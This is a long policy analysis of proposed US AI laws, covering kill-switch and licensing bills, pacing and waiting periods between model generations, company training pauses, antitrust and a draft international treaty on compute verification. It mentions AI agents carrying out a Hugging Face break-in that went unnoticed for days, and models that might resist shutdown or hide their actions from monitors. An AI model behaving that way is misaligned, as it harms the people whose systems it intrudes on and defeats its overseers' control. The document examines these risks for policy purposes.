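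The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has lower thresholds. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the ability to slow a model, cut off its users, disable particular functions or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after unintended behaviour caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary could also act before any harm, for example if a model resisted shutdown, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The response would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself. Fines for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

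The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July in its printed text, eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face break-in, though Reason reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the break-in. The timing may explain a gap in the bill. It covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it might not apply to an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face activity.

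Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against an intrusion. The 2026 cases support him, because OpenAI took eight days to discover what its agents were doing, and no one can order a halt to an attack that nobody has noticed. The requirement to keep a working shutdown method could still help, especially if companies had to rehearse it, because a developer will hesitate if it finds out during an emergency that it cannot stop one group of agents without crashing its whole service.

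Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report. The threshold is again $1 billion or 50 people, and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. The draft leaves out automated research, the fourth risk on Amodei's June list. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval is a better safeguard against abuse, but an agent can do a lot of damage before a hearing.

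### What existing powers can do

President Trump has said that the government already has the tools it needs. Export law is one of them, and it worked quickly in June 2026. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export restrictions and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But export law controls what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so it is poorly suited to regulating a training run that stays on American computers or a model that is dangerous within the United States.

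The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to contracts needed for national defence, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and demand information about an industry. President Biden's 2023 order used the information power to make developers report large training runs. The act does not create a licence for AI. A president could try to use the allocation power to direct chips away from a dangerous training run, but this would be a new use of the power and the developer would certainly sue. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

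Emergency sanctions law has a similar limit because it requires a threat that comes largely from abroad. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes a voluntary vetting system for advanced models, which Trump set up by executive order in the same month as the export restrictions.

The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would also prevent the government from using other powers in emergencies that the bill's drafters had not foreseen. The government could still act on other grounds, such as espionage.

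### Objections to licensing

The most common objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Blaze argues that large companies can afford compliance costs more easily than new competitors and have more influence over the standards. If a licence costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

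Exempting smaller companies avoids most of the cost. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. Developers' influence over standards is harder to limit. Anthropic has drafted the test it would have to pass, and The News International notes that the test's thresholds are high. An agency can ban its reviewers from having financial ties to developers and publish the reasons for its decisions. It could also let outsiders challenge approvals. Otherwise, only developers seeking to overturn refusals would appeal, and nobody would represent the people a wrongly approved model might harm.

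Trump has made nearly the opposite objection, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The same rule is unlikely both to protect the leading companies and to ruin them. A licence with weak requirements that every incumbent meets would mostly protect them, while a strict one would hurt them most because they have the most capable models.

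Thierer told Reason that companies may treat the official standard as the most they need to do and stop competing on safety. The best available answer is to keep companies liable for harm. Amodei wants them to remain responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even when they have met every requirement, so a licence would not be a defence in court.

Licensing would be hardest for open models. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not an unconnected user who has already downloaded a copy. Users can cheaply strip out an open model's safeguards, so an agency would have to test it without them, and some models that could pass as hosted services would fail as open ones. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that safety depends on giving every defender broad access to AI. Defenders would keep small open models,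 which would stay below any sensible threshold, but losing some of the strongest ones would be a real drawback of licensing.

Free speech law is a more serious obstacle to licensing in the United States than in most countries. American courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires permission before publication, and some have treated computer code as a form of speech. They have not settled whether model weights count as speech. Courts would probably uphold a rule about running agents on a company's own computers, because it regulates conduct, but a ban on publishing weights without a licence is much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

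In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for licensing films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a film, and prove its case there. Anthropic's draft comes close to meeting these requirements, because the government has to persuade a judge first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing, but the developer has to bring the lawsuit and may have to wait weeks before it can. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, that delay could be enough for them to strike down the provision.

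Officials could also use a licence to reward friends and punish critics. The Trump administration's ban on Anthropic at the Pentagon, four months before the June export restrictions, makes this concern plausible. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons for each order, a copy to Congress within three days, and an end to the order once the risk has passed. But the Secretary, a political appointee, can issue an order without the agreement of the Under Secretary whose office has the technical knowledge. A company earning $36.5 billion a year from a model would lose $4.5 billion during a 45-day provisional order, even if the order was baseless. Requiring the technical office to agree would be an easy improvement.

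Even an honest agency may lack the staff or legal power it needs. If each review takes ten specialists three months, 30 reviews a year need 75 specialists, and the agency would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the new office will be unprepared and short of resources. It also notes that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's coverage thresholds but not lower them, so the office could not extend the bill to smaller models once they had dangerous abilities. Private verifiers would ease the shortage of testers, but the government would still need enough experts to tell good verifiers from bad ones. A fee on developers could pay for those experts.

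### Prospects in Congress

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicyRisk listed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) as in committee at the end of August. Both bills will expire if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

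Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in mid-September that the bill might let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. The negotiators were also discussing giving federal courts a role in blocking unsafe models.

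Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP found no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which is extended debate used to prevent a vote. A party with 51 seats would need nine votes from the other side. Budget bills can avoid this, but a licensing system would probably not qualify because it is not mainly about the budget.

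A bill would then need the president's signature. Reuters took Trump's comments about existing powers as a sign that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Supporters could attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in 2020 over other provisions and Congress overrode him, so the tactic can work if enough of his own party agrees.

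People who want federal rules disagree about whether those rules should override state law. Jay Obernolte's office says that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws that the FRONTIER Act would override. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill would override these laws without protecting whistleblowers.

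Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* set out a different bargain, which Ball proposed in October 2025. Congress would block several kinds of state AI law for three years and require developers to disclose their safety practices, but would not regulate development. Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, though Anthropic's draft would override some state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, if the requirement concerned catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't create a federal approval requirement either, so if it passed unchanged, no government in the United States could require permission in advance. States that wanted to try licensing would have to act before Congress passed the bill, which might then override their laws.

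## Limiting the pace of development

Pacing rules limit how quickly capabilities grow, because a developer could get a licence for every model and still build new ones faster than anyone can study them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei distinguishes pacing from halting. Companies would keep training better models but take enough time over each one to secure it and align it with what people intend. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

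Proposals to slow AI development can overlap with proposals to stop it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives the US government four options, the first of which is a temporary pause in improving frontier models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until officials can enforce rules under which training can resume.

### What the extra time is for

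In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, but no major developer paused.

Amodei argues that learning about alignment from the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believes that an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

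*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a mathematical model of how to regulate a risky technology, suggests a reply. In the model, people learn partly by advancing the technology, which is risky if mistakes are permanent, and partly by waiting, which delays the benefits. Amodei is probably right that waiting in 2023 would have taught alignment researchers little. But governments could have used the time to set up incident reporting, train auditors and write standards for isolating tests, because this work didn't require AI models capable of escaping a test environment.

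The AI Futures Project also argues for starting before the need is urgent, because officials and companies would gain practice and a government that plans to wait may recognise the danger too late. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year. A six-month pause would have achieved little unless someone had used the time well, and the letter could not commit any government to do that.

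### A waiting period between generations

Recursive self-improvement speeds up when developers immediately use each new model to build its successor. In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company can still use the new model for safety and security research during those days, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

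Suppose a generation of models takes T days to build, and no work on the next generation can begin during a wait of w days. Development then runs at this fraction of its former speed:

T / (T + w)

If T is 120 days, a 14-day wait reduces the speed to 90%, a 60-day wait to 67% and a 90-day wait to 57%. Even the 90-day wait would only roughly cancel the recent 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, since 57% of 1.9 is about 1.1.

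The wait has a larger effect if development speeds up. If AI cut the building time from 120 days to 30, a 60-day wait would reduce the pace of development to a third of what it would be without the wait. However fast research became, a developer could complete only about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

In practice, work on the next generation would not stop during the wait, because the developer still has its older models. If an older model is r times as productive as the new one, it completes the equivalent of r × w days of work during the wait. The fraction becomes

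T / (T + (1 − r)w)

| Wait | No work during the wait | Older model half as productive | Older model 80% as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60 days | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| 90 days | 57% | 73% | 87% |

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that research productivity rises 9% per point on the Epoch index, which allows a guess at r. If a generation adds five points, the older model is about 65% as productive as the new one, and a 90-day wait slows development by about a fifth. The slowdown would be even smaller if much of the 120 days were spent on a pretraining run, which takes the same time whichever model helped prepare it.

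A wait also gives people time to study a model before it can tamper with its successor, which may be more valuable than the slowdown. Developers took eight days to discover the Hugging Face break-in but at least 85 days to discover Anthropic's earliest one, so a 14-day wait could be too short to find a new model's faults. Testers looking for faults would probably find them sooner, since nobody was watching closely in either case.

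The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer lag, with developers barred from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. The public would then usually get a model before developers could use it for research. The rule would also have little effect if AI didn't speed up research much, so people who doubt that AI will speed it up have less reason to object.

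Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which could be difficult when the same agent fixes both billing systems and training scripts. A developer might also get around Amodei's version by making many small improvements, none of them "significant" on its own. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full waiting period.

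### Safeguards before each threshold

OpenAI and Amodei also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. A waiting period lasts equally long however well the safety work goes, but this rule would delay developers only if the safeguards weren't ready. Suppose models reach a new threshold every six months. If developers can build the safeguards in four months while they train the next model, they lose no time. If the safeguards take nine months, developers have to wait three months at each threshold, and the pace of progress falls by a third. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to spend more on safety.

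OpenAI wants monitoring to be the main condition for passing the first threshold. That monitoring currently relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said this method may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

OpenAI's proposal for "evolving limits" goes further by restricting how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if it is perfectly aligned and its developer has met every safety requirement. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman told followers that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about," NDTV Profit reports.

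OpenAI's proposal is still far too vague to serve as a rule. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, also gives no obvious way to compare a model with people, since even much older models predict the next word better than people do.

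The AI Futures Project's ideal rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work leads to a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, or choose a slower but safer design. If three companies each stayed at the 1% limit, the combined chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% in 17 months. The group presents this as an improvement on 75% at full speed, which shows how much danger it thinks is already unavoidable.

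Nobody can currently measure the risk of an AGI accident precisely. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and officials could demand high ones for a company they disliked. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a regulator has to set the maximum permitted risk before it knows how productive safety research will be. If the regulator has also promised, for fear of foreign rivals, that no capability will be delayed by more than a year, it may be unable to keep to both limits.

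### Limits on research and a share for safety

One way to slow development is to limit the compute used for it, which is easier to measure than risk. The AI Futures Project proposes that once AI can fully automate software engineering, developers should have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities.

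Gan assumes that research speeds up less than proportionally as compute is added. If a developer changes the share of its compute that goes to capability research from x₀ to x, the pace of progress changes by a factor of

(x / x₀)^ε

With ε = 1/2, halving the share reduces the pace to 71% of its original level. Cutting the share from 50%, Gan's starting point, to 5% reduces the pace to 32%. The AI Futures Project expects some safety research to improve capabilities too, adding the equivalent of another 5% of compute, so the pace would fall only to 45%.

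A limit set as a share of compute also loosens as developers buy more chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so after about 20 months the 5% share would contain as much compute as the 50% share did at the start. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant share provides most of its extra time early, when models are less capable. It would prefer that time later, when the risks are higher and AI can contribute more to safety research.

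The customer requirement would be a drastic change for some companies. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to purposes other than serving paying customers. That company would have to raise the customers' share from at most 27% to 70%, and it might not find enough buyers. Developers could also use customers to get around the rule, for example by paying a customer to generate training data with the developer's model. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would have auditors inside each company check how it uses its chips.

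Auditors would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects are both. The group would therefore make developers publish the code and results of anything they count towards the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But researchers might then avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models, because publishing the results could reveal how the models work. The group suggests starting at about 5%, allowing auditors to approve some redactions, and raising the share once the system works.

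Voluntary promises of this kind have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised compute.

Gan's simulations suggest that more safety research could do more to prevent a catastrophe than slower development. If the chance of a catastrophe is 75% at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers it to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point. Nobody has tested the model's assumptions about safety research. The results also depend on how the company uses its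 compute. For the developer that uses 73% of its compute for purposes other than serving customers, Gan finds that customers lose less if the compute comes from capability research.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their work voluntarily, which gives some evidence of what slowing down costs and achieves.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What continued | Use of the time |
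|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Some reinforcement learning, work on its next Astra model and a quarter of production engineering projects | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning | Other development, more slowly | Engineers worked on securing the company's systems |
| OpenAI, from September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No published end date | Product releases, including two models on 17 November | Safety and security work |
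| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Small-scale research and product releases, including two models on 9 November | Protection of model weights, and alignment |

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the first pause, and Axios reported its length. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost," but gives no figure. It also has not said whether the November models had finished training before the pause, so their release does not show how much the pause delayed development.

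Anthropic has delayed training its latest AI model by six weeks over safety concerns. Mynavi News reports that the company has used the time to move dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has begun to restrict its most sensitive training to computing clusters that few people can access, and it is reviewing its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Amodei said no single incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory, according to an AP report published by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

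A single delay pushes back the schedule but doesn't slow later development, unlike a waiting period that applies to every generation of models. It won't be clear whether Anthropic's delay improves safety until outsiders can examine the resulting model.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei's proposals in September, but Google continued to release new models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three new Gemini 4 models on 10, 12 and 18 November, after another in October. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports that in Google's own comparison, the last of them, Neon, scored 61 on a widely used index of AI ability, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 57.

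These releases are weak evidence that Google took advantage of its rivals. Google had probably trained the models before the later pauses began, and OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models in the same ten days. A delay in pretraining affects products only months later, so any competitive harm to Anthropic should start to appear in 2027.

### Too little, or self-serving

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, the waits add up to 84 days. He compares Amodei to a motorist near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

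Häggström's arithmetic is right, though it may overstate the delay because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Over the same six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, within the year or two Amodei says he wants. The legal proposal is therefore much more serious than the voluntary one, although older models would reduce its effect too.

Häggström also argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Rosenbacke and colleagues present the opposing case that a company that stops alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Whether a company should stop alone depends partly on whether doing so would persuade others to follow, and no leading developer has tried it.

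Slowing US development could also help China catch up, though less than the size of the American lead suggests. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to close it if US development halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and if US companies used the time to prevent theft, their lead could even grow.

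Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Amodei published his second essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and cannot check when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work during the 14 days.

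The complaint about verification is fair, and evaluators inside the company could answer it if Anthropic showed them the training schedule and the new model's activity logs. The charge of self-interest is harder to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic had also given up some of its lead earlier in the year by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

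### Competition law

The companies could avoid the disadvantage of slowing down alone by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), claiming that the companies had agreed to slow development and so made subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually. The plaintiffs' main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay on the day he published it.

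That may not be enough, because a court would need to find an actual agreement, and companies can reach similar decisions separately. If there was an agreement, good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, such bidding led to unsafe structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad.

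Competition lawyers disagree about how antitrust law applies to agreements to slow AI development. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies have weakened their legal position by talking about slowing down. He says they would have been safer proposing joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition.

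Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Companies also lack official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between companies or at least make them possible. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* that Altman has said companies can begin without an exemption.

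A broad exemption could protect agreements that have little to do with safety, such as one to delay cheaper products. Congress could avoid most of the problem by imposing the waiting period itself, because companies would then not need an agreement with their rivals. Companies may lawfully campaign together for such a law. Until it passes, each can slow down without legal risk only by deciding to on its own, and its rivals remain free to continue.

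## Pausing or banning development, and checking that rivals comply

Pacing rules delay more capable models but don't prevent them, even when developers obey every rule. Some legislators and researchers therefore want governments to stop frontier development, either temporarily (a pause) or with no end date (a ban). One country can fairly easily write a halt into law, but keeping it in place is much harder because that country will want to know that its rivals have stopped too.

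### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September.

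The scope of the ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence, which its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described in two ways. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains." The first wording would permanently ban AGI as well as superintelligence, and some people would argue that it already covers existing models. The second might allow a system that matched human performance without exceeding it. Both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

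The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Tying the end of the pause to a working regulator makes sense, but it gives a lot of power to whoever sets up the department. A president who wanted faster development could end the pause within months by approving weak rules, while a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong it for years.

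The penalties are far heavier than those in the licensing bills. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action forcing the company to dissolve. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, as they can for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, though it could never be sure that every copy had been destroyed.

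One objection is that a permanent ban is too broad. It would apply even if researchers found a reliable way to make superintelligence safe, and a definition based on general ability could also cover useful systems that pose little danger. Congress could repeal the ban, but only with the same majorities needed to pass it. A ban with conditions for lifting it would avoid much of this problem.

A researcher on OpenAI's safety systems and a Google DeepMind engineer, who spoke only for himself, endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times thought it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of 2026. It goes much further than the licensing bills, so it would probably struggle in the next Congress too. Public opinion is more favourable to its general aim. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and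 8% said too slowly. But someone who thinks development is too fast may still oppose a ban.

### A draft agreement between states

The Sanders-Casar bill directs the United States to seek international agreements but does not set out their terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods is likely to kill everyone.

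The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. The main limits are on training compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
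| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned above 10^23 |

The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than that. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below the frontier because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because algorithms may become more efficient before the agreement starts. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

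The agreement would let people keep using existing models, including today's chatbots. It would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as misuse. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

### Finding and registering the chips

Verification starts with chips because they are the hardest part of AI development to hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* notes that one of these machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most new AI chips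 as they are made. China's chip industry is growing, though, so inspectors would need access there too.

Counting the chips that companies have already bought is harder. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a monitored data centre. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters would still own their chips but would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors confirmed that they had been destroyed.

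Governments could look for undeclared clusters by checking sales records, watching for unusual electricity use and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 chips is well below what inspectors could reliably detect, so it would depend heavily on owners obeying the law and on whistleblowers reporting those who didn't.

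### What 16 chips can do

The limit on cluster size is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. If n chips each perform s operations a second and work at a fraction u of their full speed, then C operations take

time = C / (n × s × u)

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. At 40% of full speed, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to perform 10^24 operations.

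Scher and colleagues estimate only two years. They assume that the chips run at 50% of full speed and use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 work about twice as fast. Their draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so two years is the safer estimate for judging the limit. Reaching 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, would take about a week.

An evader could also combine clusters. If 100 hidden clusters of 16 H100s each worked together with no loss of speed, they could reach 10^24 operations in about a week. At 2025 prices of around $500,000 per cluster, the chips would cost about $50 million, which many companies and any government could afford. In practice, training across scattered sites is slower because the chips have to exchange so much data. The draft bans networking small clusters to get around the limit, as well as research into better ways of doing so.

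That is still far from matching the leading companies. According to Mint, training a model significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, the evader would also have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else.

The cluster limit does much less to stop people from running models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Barnett puts the size of the top open models at around 1,000 gigabytes, so an unregistered cluster could run one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable because running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. This is probably the part of the proposal that has become most outdated, given METR's view that using AI in research probably explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If hidden copies of a model could do useful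 AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used models as well as how they trained them.

### Telling training from running a model

Inspectors at a registered data centre have to confirm that the chips are only running approved models. Chips training a large model together must exchange data constantly, while chips running one exchange much less. Connecting the chips with slow cables would therefore make large-scale training impractical but still let them run models for users. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic.

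Operators would also declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun some of that work to check that the results matched. If inspectors reran a random 1% of the declared jobs, and an operator had disguised an illegal training run as 300 ordinary jobs, the inspectors would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all of them. The check works only if inspectors know about all the chips, because an operator would not declare jobs on hidden ones.

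Security features built into the chips could eventually do much of this checking remotely. Scher and colleagues expect it will take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a government's attempts to bypass them. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site. If they couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. Military data centres are the hardest to check because the draft allows less physical access to sensitive sites, which are also where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project.

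Countries could also request inspections of suspicious sites. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection would need the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. A two-member council would need a different version, such as letting either member order a certain number of inspections a year without the other's consent. Under the draft, each country's intelligence agencies would continue to watch the other country, which would partly make up for the veto.

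### Limits on research

More efficient training methods would steadily weaken any compute limit, so the draft would also ban or closely monitor research on better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered clusters, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for specific purposes, such as diagnosing disease.

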